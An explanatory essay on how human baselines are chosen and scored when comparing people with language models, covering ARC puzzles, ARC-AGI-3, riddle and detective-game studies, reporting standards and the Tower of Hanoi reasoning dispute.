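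People would need to be tested on both versions of each problem, so that their drop in accuracy could be compared with the model's. If people fell from 95% to 90% and a model fell from 95% to 60%, the model would clearly be more distractible. If both fell to 80%, the drop would be little evidence of a weakness specific to machines. Picking out the relevant numbers, unlike interpreting the unclear "she", is arguably part of solving a word problem, so a model that fails at it does lack a relevant ability. Both results are from 2023, and language models have become much better at mathematics since.

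### What people receive and models may not

People who take part in experiments usually get more than the question. They get instructions, often an example or some practice, and sometimes feedback. Researchers may also check that they are paying attention and discard the data of those who are not. The studies in this section differ in how much of this help they gave to each side:

| Study | People | Models |
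|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Mitchell, letter strings | Tried an example and then saw its solution; two attention checks | The alphabet and the problem, in the best of three prompt formats |
| Lampinen and colleagues, card task | Could change their choice before continuing | Wrote both cards at once |
| *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* | Matching instructions; a screen that blocked invalid choices | Matching instructions; free to reply with anything |
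| Kotovsky and Kushmerick, monsters and globes | Took back illegal moves and saw the broken rule again | Not tested |

Even a single example may matter. Lewis and Mitchell describe both people and models as solving the problems "zero-shot", which means without examples, but the people had already tried one problem and seen the answer. In Hardt's test of nested clauses, GPT-4 did far better with five examples than with none. Examples are fair in a test of applying a rule, because they only make clear what the researcher wants. When the test is of coping with an unfamiliar problem, working that out may be part of the task, and then people should not get an example either.

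Feedback probably matters more. People in the monster experiments learned the rules largely by breaking them. After each illegal move, they had to undo it and reread the rule. The puzzle became easy once they no longer had to think about the rules. A model that must write its whole solution in one go gets no such correction, and one illegal move can invalidate everything after it.

Attention checks raise the human score by removing people who weren't trying. The effect can be small, as in Lewis and Mitchell's study, where the checks removed 4 of 263 people. Models have no equivalent filter, and a reply in the wrong format usually counts as a wrong answer. A researcher who discards careless people but keeps malformed replies is excluding lapses from the human score and not from the model's. The simplest remedy is to report both scores with and without these exclusions.

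People can also improve with practice during the test itself. Each of Lewis and Mitchell's participants solved 14 letter-string problems in a row, while each prompt to the models contained only one. Researchers could leave the earlier problems in the model's context window, or they could score only the first problem that each person solved. The second option is stricter, but it would leave 263 human answers instead of nearly 3,700.

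## Which people are tested and how they are scored

Discarding careless participants changes whose ability the human score describes, and so does the choice of whom to test and how to combine their results. A human baseline may be the average of paid online workers, the average of experts, the best score in a group, or the share of questions that at least one person in the group solved. Reports use "human performance" for all of these, and on the same test they can be nearly 50 points apart.

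### One set of puzzles, several human scores

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result exactly. Solving the puzzles requires no language or specialist knowledge, and for years people did far better on them than AI systems.

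To measure the difference, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Most of them got five puzzles, drawn at random from one of two sets of 400, and ten to twelve people on average tried each puzzle. They had three tries and learned after each one only whether it was right. These are the results for the harder set, next to those of the leading AI system of the time, a program built around GPT-4o:

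| | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 95.8% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o system | 38.5% | 42.0% | not reported |

With two tries, the AI system was 18 points behind the average person and 56 points behind the group. The first row estimates how well one randomly chosen paid worker will do. The second estimates how well about ten workers can do between them if someone who knows the answer picks out the correct response. No individual scored 98.8%, because nobody tried more than ten puzzles. The comparable figure for a model would be the share of puzzles that at least one of ten runs solved.

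LeGris and colleagues treat the second row as the better measure of human competence, since the average would change with pay, time pressure or the mix of people. It does show that the puzzles are solvable. But it is a generous standard, because a group of ten rarely fails. If each person solves a puzzle with probability p, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that one person solves it | At least one of ten | At least two of ten |
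|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 62.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 26.4% |

A puzzle that four out of five people fail still has an 89% chance of counting as solvable.

It is easy to compare a model's score with the wrong human figure. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), a study of a detective game, mentions in passing that people solve 98% of ARC puzzles while an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved only 76%, but doesn't say which people. The average worker scored 64.2% on the harder public set even with three tries, so o3 had already passed the average worker unless its puzzles were much easier.

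### What extra tries are worth

The same formula applies to one person who tries repeatedly. Someone with a 60% chance on each independent try would succeed within three tries 93.6% of the time. On the easier ARC set, people succeeded 59.9% of the time on their first try, but only 72.6% within two tries and 76.2% within three.

Repeated tries at a puzzle aren't independent. Someone who has misunderstood the rule may keep applying the same wrong idea, and puzzles differ in difficulty. Suppose people have a 95% chance of solving an easy puzzle on each try and a 25% chance of solving a hard one, and half the puzzles are easy. The average score is 60% after one try but only 79% after three, because extra tries add little on the easy puzzles and often fail on the hard ones. So a published three-try score can't be converted into a one-try score by formula, and a fair comparison has to give people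 and machines the same number of tries.

Giving people and machines the same number of tries may not help them equally. On the harder set, the average person led the GPT-4o system by 9 points after one try and by 18 after two. LeGris and colleagues infer that people are better at learning from minimal feedback. But the GPT-4o system generated about 8,000 candidate programs and submitted their two most common outputs. Its second answer was chosen without any feedback on the first, whereas people could rethink after learning that their first answer was wrong. The gap may have grown only because of this difference in feedback.

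### Coloured grids and rows of digits

People saw the puzzles as coloured squares and drew their answers with tools for copying, filling and undoing. One of the AI systems in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple prompt, got each grid as text, with a number for each colour and a list for each row. It solved 20.7% of a sample of 150 puzzles with two tries.

A grid written as text contains the same information as a picture of it, but some patterns are harder to find in the text. A person looking at the picture sees a vertical line as easily as a horizontal one. In the text of a grid 20 squares wide, the squares of a horizontal line are next to each other, while each square of a vertical line is 20 numbers away from the next. If the test is meant to measure how well someone finds rules, recovering the picture from the text is an auxiliary demand.

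The GPT-4o system received images as well as text, so the format can't explain all of its deficit. To measure how much the digits matter, researchers would also have to test people on rows of digits, the missing condition in the four-condition design. Most people would probably start by colouring in the grid on paper, and would do badly if they couldn't.

The format used to test people can cause errors of its own. About 30% of people's wrong answers had the wrong grid size, compared with 8% to 10% for the two AI systems. About a tenth of people's wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen.

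### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the still grids with 135 small games. Players are told which actions are available but not the rules or the goal, and have to discover both by playing.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each game usually had ten or more players, and each player got one attempt. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that were too hard and kept only those that at least two people finished. It therefore reports that people can solve 100% of the games.

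For the 25 games whose full results are public, people made 342 attempts and finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest.

A model's score also depends on how many actions it uses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for each completed level is:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

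The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. Thinking between moves does not count as an action.

According to The Decoder, the baseline was originally the second-best result among ten first-time players, with the best left out as a possible outlier. ARC Prize moved to the median, which is less strict, after finding that one lucky early choice could set a target that good play could not reach.

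People who fail a level have no effect on its baseline, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical player would get. In the game sp80, 2 of the 12 players finished all six levels. Someone who completes only the first level can score about 5%, because that level has 1 of the 21 points of weight (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6). If all 12 had matched the baseline on every level they completed, they would have averaged about 34%.

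momom2, a commenter on an online forum, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The complaint about the 100% is fair, since ARC Prize's selection of games guaranteed it. But the best models did score below 1% in March, and the average player would have scored far more, so the gap was real and large at that time.

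In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning from earlier moves and condense long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. Eight of 11 people had finished that game.

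By September, the score of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra depended on the same choice. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The second set-up is closer to the human test, because the players kept their memories between moves. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in that set-up.

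Smaller systems have caught up too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an open model that ran offline on four graphics chips for 12 hours and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the grid puzzles. Faisal reports that the winning entry in that competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The human figure of 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people, out of an average of nine or ten, solved at least part of each puzzle. A score of 91.25% therefore doesn't show that the system is worse than any particular person.

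### Riddles and overlapping intervals

The average can also mislead when the people tested differ widely. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, tested 38 language models on Japanese children's riddles, which rely on puns, numbers that sound like words, and parts of written characters. In an online survey, 126 people each answered 20 riddles from a set of 120. They averaged 52.9%, compared with 17.6% for reasoning models and 7.6% for other models. GPT-5 scored far higher than the other models tested, and its score fell within the 95% confidence interval for the human average (46.6% to 59.2%).

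That interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, not the range in which most people scored. An interval of ±6.3 points for 126 people implies a standard deviation of about 36 points, a very large spread on a scale from 0 to 100. The most common scores were 0 and 20 out of 20, so a model that gets half the riddles right matches the average without resembling most of the people.

Mizumoto and colleagues see the two peaks as typical of insight problems, where a solver either sees the trick or doesn't. That would explain an all-or-nothing result on one riddle better than on 20. If everyone had a 53% chance on each riddle, a given person would get all 20 right about three times in a million. Some people may be very good at these riddles. Others may not have tried, or may have looked up the answers, which were one click away on the public website the riddles came from.

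The researchers warn that a GPT-5 score within the interval does not show that the model equals people. Intervals are wider in studies with fewer participants, so a small enough study would place almost any model "within the human range". Two intervals can also overlap when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. For example, the intervals 50 ± 6 and 60 ± 6 overlap, but the difference is 10 ± 8.5, which excludes zero.

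To show that two scores are equal for practical purposes, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin within which a difference would not matter, such as 5 points. The researcher then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the scores. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, the scores are equivalent within that margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One tests whether the model is no more than 5 points worse than people, and the other whether it is no more than 5 points better.

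Suppose a model got 53% of the 120 riddles right. The standard error is about 4.6 points for its score and about 3.2 for the human average, which gives about 5.6 for the difference (the square root of 4.6² + 3.2²). The 90% interval for the difference is roughly −9 to +9 points, so the model would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5.

To pass with the 5-point margin, the study would need to test more people as well as give the model more riddles, because the uncertainty in the human average alone gives an interval of about ±5.3 points.

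### Five detectives

Leelawat and Griffin had an even smaller human group. They adapted a board game in which players solve a Sherlock Holmes case by visiting locations and reading clues. Players answered the same questions after the introduction and again after each location, so they scored points for solving a case and more points for solving it early. An automated grader marked each answer from 0 to 3, and it agreed with human markers almost as often as they agreed with each other.

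Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the lower quarter of the human range to about the top 5%. Leelawat and Griffin attribute about half of the rise to steady improvement and half to the arrival of reasoning models.

The human scores came from five computer science undergraduates at University College London, who averaged 1.43 and ranged from 0.89 to 1.80. GPT-5 scored 2.10. To turn this into a percentile, the researchers assumed human scores follow a bell curve. The five scores have a standard deviation of 0.31, so GPT-5 was 2.1 standard deviations above the average, which is the 98th percentile on a bell curve.

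No student scored as high as GPT-5, so its estimated percentile depends on the assumed bell curve. After allowing for the small numbers of people, questions and runs, the researchers gave a range from the 86th to the 100th percentile. Without the bell curve, the main evidence is that GPT-5 beat all five students. A model at the 55th percentile would beat five randomly chosen students 5% of the time (0.55^5), so the ranking alone shows little more than that GPT-5 is above average for such students.

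The study also describes GPT-4.1 as performing at average human level, at an estimated 53rd percentile. The interval for that estimate runs from 0 to 91, which covers almost any level of ability. The study's "expert" level is the 95th percentile of the same curve, not the score of anyone who solves cases for a living.

### Pay, fatigue and workers who use AI

A human score also depends on how hard people try, and the studies gave them very different reasons to:

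| Study | Basic pay | Reward for success |
|---|---|---|
| LeGris and colleagues, ARC | $10 for about 25 minutes | $1 for solving and describing one puzzle, chosen at random |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 | About $130 for 90 minutes | $5 for each game finished |
| Leelawat and Griffin, detective game | London Living Wage for time spent | Double pay for the best scorer on each case |

Workers given five ARC puzzles earned an average of 20 cents for each additional puzzle they solved. People spent more than six minutes per try on the harder set, so they had little financial reason to persist. On that set, 242 of 946 people left before finishing. The average score is 55.9% if all their missing puzzles count as failures and 68.9% if they count as successes. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but the 13-point range is larger than many published gaps between people and models.

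Players in the detective game were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush. But Leelawat and Griffin suspect that doubling the winner's pay discouraged players who didn't expect to win. Players who took 75 minutes per case scored about 0.60 higher than those who took 50. The better players may have been more patient, but if the extra time caused the higher scores, the average student could have come close to GPT-5 by working longer.

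People tire during long tests. LeGris's team halved the number of puzzles from ten to five partway through the study to keep people from leaving. Random question order prevents fatigue from making particular questions look hard, but fatigue still lowers the average score. A model that gets each question in a fresh context window has no equivalent problem. Researchers can check for fatigue by comparing people's accuracy on their first and last questions, although practice may hide some of the decline.

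Online workers can also paste the questions into a chatbot. If a share q of them do so, people alone would score h and the chatbot scores m, the measured baseline is:

(1 − q) × h + q × m

In a made-up example where people score 60%, a chatbot scores 95% and 20% of workers use the chatbot, the human baseline rises from 60% to 67%. It would keep rising as chatbots improved, and researchers would be comparing new models partly with older ones. In 2024 this kind of cheating would probably have lowered people's ARC scores, because the leading systems did worse than people, but now it would raise them. A supervised test centre like ARC Prize's prevents most of it but costs far more per person.

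### What a report should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has a short list of items on human baselines that apply just as well to reasoning tests. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the number of people and their qualifications, including the field and experience of anyone called an expert
- summary statistics for their performance
- the time they had
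- the resources they could use, such as internet access or specialist software

For full credit, a report must also explain how the developers recruited and motivated people, how long a typical question actually took, and how uncertain the human score is. It must disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as recruiting every expert from one research group. The standard gives an invented example in which 15 experts with doctorates get up to eight hours, $200 an hour plus bonuses, and access to everything on the internet except AI tools.

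The standard addresses the risk that a poorly motivated group will set too low a baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a reasoning test, the same mistake overstates the model's ability.

*STREAM* has no separate item for the number of tries or for people who quit. Either could change the human average on the harder ARC set by more than ten points, so a report on a reasoning test should include both. It should also specify whether its human figure is an average, a best score or the share of questions that at least one person solved.

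## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models fail completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles get long enough. Newspapers covered it, critics replied within days, and a revised version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The dispute was over whether memory, written working, output length or format excuses a failure. Neither Apple's study nor the studies that replied to it most directly included tests of people on the puzzles.

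### What Apple tested

Apple's researchers wanted a test that they could make harder one step at a time. Mathematics competitions don't allow this, and models may have seen the questions before. To support the second point, the researchers compared scores from two years of the AIME competition. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, but models scored lower, perhaps because their training text had included the 2024 questions. This is a good use of a human baseline, but the researchers didn't provide one for the four puzzles they chose instead.

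| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first peg to the third | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a row with one empty square | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with n |

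Each model got 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained the rules and a solved three-disk example. The models had to list every move as three numbers (the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to). A program simulated the moves. An attempt failed if any move was illegal, but the solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

The reasoning models, which included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, did well on small towers, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and solved none that were slightly larger. Their chains of thought got shorter near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Ordinary models failed earlier, but on the smallest puzzles they did as well as the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. Giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle made almost no difference. *The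 Illusion of Thinking* concludes that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### How small mistakes add up

Some collapse is inevitable on a test like this. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and always fatal, its chance of solving n disks in the fewest moves is:

p^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
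|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model must get 99.73% of its moves right to have even odds of solving eight disks. A model with 99.9% accuracy would usually solve eight disks but almost never twelve, although its skill at choosing a move is the same. A sudden drop in score is therefore not evidence of a sudden drop in ability. In a later paper that introduces its own puzzle tests, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) propose that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But they also give the formula above, which produces an abrupt collapse even when accuracy per move is constant.

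Apple's data don't fit the simplest version of this arithmetic, though, in which the error rate per move is constant. At eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 (the revised paper gives both figures). One mistake in 40 moves would explain why the models failed at eight disks, but at that rate they would have solved five disks only 46% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time must get about 99.8% of its moves right, and at that rate it should solve eight disks about two times in three. So the models made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle, and a theory of the collapse has to explain why.

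Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier on some larger puzzles. It often made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is a short comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. It argued that the models could solve the puzzle but deliberately left the list of moves incomplete because of its length. In one replication, a model ended its list with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A program that checks only the finished list cannot distinguish such an answer from a failure to reason.

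An early version of the comment also seemed to show that the 64,000-token limit forced the models to fail where they did. Lawsen had assumed that they rewrote the whole list of moves after every move, which would reach the limit at six or seven disks, but corrected the calculation after readers objected that models don't do this. At about ten tokens per move, the list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and even twelve disks take only about 41,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and now says the models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

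Apple replies that the models went wrong long before length could matter. A model that makes an illegal move at move 40 of 255 has made an error, not stopped early. The revised paper also drops all towers above twelve disks. This seems to me a convincing reply to the claim about hard limits, but it only partly answers the claim about stopping early, because abandoned lists also count as failures. Counting them separately from illegal moves would help. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi to study how models behave under what it calls "context anxiety", so researchers are starting to treat early stopping as a behaviour of its own.

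Other critics blamed the random choice of tokens, since a bad one will sometimes come up in a list thousands of tokens long. Apple's researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always took the most likely token, and it did slightly worse. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it picked at random. (A score of 18.2% isn't possible with 25 attempts, but 4 out of 22 would give it. Apple discarded answers in the wrong format, and this may be why.)

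Lawsen's most interesting evidence comes from asking models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, rather than for the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program appears in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered it. Still, someone who can write the program knows how to solve the puzzle in at least one reasonable sense. The models failed to carry out all 32,767 moves without a slip, and most programmers would fail at that too.

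Apple's researchers object to programs for the same reason that a teacher bans software from an integration exam. The teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the student understands. The comparison is fair for one integral, but an exam that set 255 of them and gave no marks to anyone who made a single mistake would test stamina more than understanding.

### Following instructions

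Apple found that giving models a ready-made procedure didn't help them. This looks like the strongest evidence for a limit on reasoning, because following instructions should be easier than inventing them, but the procedure only removes the need to discover a method and leaves all the bookkeeping. It is the standard recursive procedure. To move eight disks, the solver moves the top seven to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the seven on top of it. The seven are moved in the same way, and so on down. Someone who follows this has to keep up to eight unfinished jobs in mind, and Apple's prompt adds that they should also track which disk is on top of each peg.

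A much less demanding rule is to move the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on every even-numbered move to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. A person using it needs only to see the pegs and remember the last move.

If the models already knew the recursive procedure, telling them would not help. Apple's researchers tested this explanation on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no benefit. But their procedure for that puzzle tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to search for the solution. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from EPFL and Apple, later gave a rule for Checker Jumping that identifies a good move from any position. With that rule and one move per request, o4-mini could still solve some puzzles with 11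 checkers of each colour, which take 143 moves. Apple had reported collapse at four of each colour, or 24 moves. The models were different, so not all of the improvement is due to the instructions.

### The impossible river crossings

Lawsen also noticed that some of Apple's river crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, nobody can get six or more pairs across, but Apple had mistakenly scored every model zero on those puzzles. Apple's researchers now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and argue that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

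Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) weaken that defence in their replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings, ten times each. It had little trouble when the boat held two, the size Apple used for three pairs, and it solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three.

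In the river-crossing puzzle, a hundred pairs of actors and agents can cross in a boat for four if one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over one pair at a time. This takes 99 trips across and 98 back, and no actor is ever without their agent. A patient child could do it. Five pairs with a boat for three are harder to get across, because hardly any sequence of trips works. The number of moves in a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning it takes, as Lawsen had argued, and in the Tower of Hanoi it mostly measures how long the solver can keep going.

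### Showing the model the pegs

A person with a real tower can see where every disk is. The models Apple tested had to work it out from the starting position and their own list of moves. If keeping track of the disks was the problem, showing the models the current position should have helped.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Although every answer was short, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also used fewer tokens per request on the towers it couldn't solve, which is hard to explain as an attempt to stay within the output limit. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on, mostly because they made legal moves that led back to earlier positions.

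In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play one move at a time, with software that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. This is close to what a person gets from a wooden puzzle. The models did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions, and at eight disks they repeated their earlier move from such a position about 40% of the time, although they could see the full record of their moves. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test the reasoning versions of these models in the interactive game, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

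These results count against the idea that the models failed only because they lost track of the disks. They don't show that the models can't plan, because starting from the middle of a solution is a different problem from continuing one. Someone who has just made 100 correct moves can carry on with the pattern. Someone who finds a half-solved tower has to work out the next move afresh, and there is a way to do it:

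1. Start with the largest disk, and make the third peg its goal.
2. If the disk is on its goal, give the next smaller disk the same goal.
3. If it isn't, note the disk and its goal. The next smaller disk must get out of the way, so its goal is the peg that the larger disk is neither on nor going to.
4. Carry on down to the smallest disk. The last disk noted is the one to move, to the goal noted for it.

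The method takes eight short steps for each move of an eight-disk tower. These steps are easy with a pencil, but a person who doesn't know the method will probably make aimless moves, as Kotovsky and Kushmerick's participants did while learning the rules. Asking the models for a few moves at a time therefore removed one burden and may have added another.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, a system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap language model that is not a reasoning model. Each request gave the model the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next move. The model had to return that one move and the resulting position, which ordinary software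 passed on to the next request.

The software also took votes. It asked the same question several times and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first is:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The model's mistake rate was about 1 in 1,000 when its answers were short. At that rate, using a single answer per move would almost never complete a million moves. Requiring a two-vote lead for each move would succeed about 35% of the time, and requiring a three-vote lead about 99.9%.

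The software discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. The model's error rate rose to around 1 in 10 past about 700 tokens, so a long answer was a warning sign that its reasoning had gone wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues also measured error rates on towers of different heights. When each request covered a single move, the rate hardly changed as they added disks. In Apple's test, the rate evidently rose between five disks and eight. The difference suggests that the errors come from doing the whole job in one long answer, where old positions and moves build up in the context window and may interfere with the current move, rather than from the number of disks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and Meyerson's requests included the rule.

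| Study | Current position shown | Rule for choosing moves given | Moves per request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Thinking* | At the start only | In one version | All | Collapse from seven or eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | At each request | No | A few | Failure from about eight disks |
| Su and colleagues | After every move | No | One | Worse than writing the whole list |
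| Meyerson and colleagues | At each request | Yes | One, with voting | 20 disks solved |

The result in the last row refutes the idea that language models have a minimum error rate that puts long, exact procedures out of reach. It does not show that GPT-4.1 mini can plan a million moves ahead, because the researchers supplied the plan and software handled the memory.

Voting works only if mistakes are scattered. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini had at most an 8% chance of error on any one move of the Tower of Hanoi, up to twelve disks, which voting can easily correct. In Checker Jumping, the mistakes were concentrated on a few moves. When copying a long row of red checkers, the model sometimes left one out, and on the worst moves it did so more than half the time. Voting then makes errors more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time on some move and otherwise repeats the same mistake,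 the right answer reaches a three-vote lead first only 23% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé got past some of these moves by having the model write out the next eight moves from several recent positions, then using a vote to find what the runs had in common. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so which moves are hard depends more on the model than on the puzzle.

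### Newer models

Later models do better on the tower even without help. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, gave GPT-5-mini towers of increasing height and told it to use the fewest possible moves, which Apple had not required. It solved 73% of them on its own and 91% when it translated the puzzle into a formal language and passed it to a conventional planning program.

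Utsho and colleagues tested six models at several levels of difficulty. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro was among the models that collapsed, although it beat the others on a hard logic task. In this study, a model "collapses" if it does not give a complete, readable answer within its budget, and "fails" if its complete answer contains an illegal move. A strong model's collapse may therefore be the early stopping that Lawsen described.

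These results cover only models released up to early 2026, and several stronger ones have come out since. GPT-5-mini's score is enough to show that the failure at eight disks was specific to models from early 2025.

### People and the tower

Psychologists have studied the Tower of Hanoi for half a century, mostly to find out how people learn to solve it. In 1975 Herbert Simon compared several successful strategies that differ greatly in how much memory they require. The recursive strategy requires the solver to remember a stack of postponed goals, while the rule of moving the smallest disk every other turn requires the solver to remember almost nothing. Two people who both solve the puzzle may therefore be doing very different amounts of mental work.

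In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Simon published a detailed study of one person who worked through the five-disk puzzle several times while thinking aloud. At first the person mainly tried moves and avoided ones that undid earlier progress. Over the session, without being taught, the person began to plan backwards from the largest disk, and finally to treat a whole stack as one thing to be moved. Later experiments, including one by John Anderson and Scott Douglass in 2001, found that people slow down at the moves where they have to recall a goal they put aside earlier, as one would expect if the postponed goals make the puzzle hard.

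In this research people could see the disks, and the puzzles were short (five disks take 31 moves). We can learn little from it about how often someone would slip when writing out the 255 moves for eight disks as rows of numbers, with no tower to look at. Eight disks are more than most people can hold in working memory, so nearly everyone would probably fail in their heads, and many would fail well below eight. With paper, a careful person could finish by redrawing the pegs after each move. At five seconds a move, eight disks take 21 minutes, ten take 85 minutes and twelve take almost six hours, and drawing the pegs would add a good deal to that.

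Paper and a visible tower also help people catch their own mistakes. Someone who slips on 1% of moves has an 8% chance of solving eight disks. If they notice and correct nine slips out of ten, their effective error rate is 0.1%, and the chance rises to 77%. Illegal moves are obvious on a real tower, where a large disk sits visibly on a small one, but a list of numbers doesn't make them obvious to a person or a model.

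### A test with people in it

A fair test would give people Apple's task, with the same rules, the same three-disk example and the same number format, and then vary the help that each side gets:

| Help | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Type the moves from memory, each one vanishing once typed | Write the moves at once, with no chain of thought |
| Written working | Scrap paper | Chain of thought |
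| Pegs in view | A screen that shows the position after every move | Software that reports the position after every move |
| Pegs and a rule | The same, with the rule about the smallest disk | The same, with the rule in the prompt |

The first row is a looser match than the others because a model can still look back at the moves it has written.

People and models would both get towers of three to ten disks. The researchers should record the first illegal move and the rate of slips at each stage of the move list, along with the final result, and count people who give up and models that stop early as a separate kind of failure. They could also shuffle the disk numbers so that neither group can recite a familiar sequence. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a prompt that labels ten disks in a scrambled order, explains how to work out any move from its number, and asks for only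 the first 30 moves.

If most people with scrap paper solved eight disks and a model with a chain of thought did not, the model would be worse than people at carrying out a long procedure with notes, and the format could not explain the difference. If people did badly in the first two rows and well in the third, most of the difficulty would lie in tracking the disks through a list of numbers, and models' failures in the first two rows would be weak evidence about whether they can plan. A slip rate that rises along the list for models but stays flat for people would suggest that the two fail for different reasons, even if they scored the same at eight disks.

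### Marcus's objection

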